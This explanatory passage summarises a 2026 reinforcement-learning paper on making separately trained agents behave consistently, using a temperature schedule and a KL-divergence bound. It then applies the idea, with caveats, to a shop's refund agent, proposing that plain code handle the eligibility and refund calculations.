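Two training runs with the same settings can produce agents that behave differently. To address this, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training should aim for consistency as well as high reward. On 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah-like robot run, their method reduced these differences by a factor of up to about 100. It also cut the variance of the agents' scores by about half without lowering performance, although training needed somewhat more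 data.

The method achieves this by using a temperature setting to make each agent's actions more random during training. Suppose one training run rates two actions at 1 and 0, and another rates them at 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0.1, each agent almost always takes the action it rates higher, so the two nearly always disagree. At a temperature of 5, each takes its higher-rated action only 55 percent of the time, so the two behave almost alike. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Hussing and colleagues prove that this divergence between the agents' choices is at most 2κ if the temperature is at least the largest difference between the two sets of ratings, divided by a number κ. In practice, the temperature starts high and falls as the ratings become more certain.

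These results support keeping an agent's behavior consistent between versions, which the shop would value if its supplier retrained the model every month. They don't support training an agent to repeat one transcript, and a method for simulated robots may not work on a language model that handles refunds.

The shop can get much of the repeatability it needs without retraining. Ordinary code can decide whether a request falls within 30 days and calculate the refund, while the agent gathers the facts and writes to the customer. If the law requires a particular sentence in every refund message, a run that rewords it is a genuine failure.
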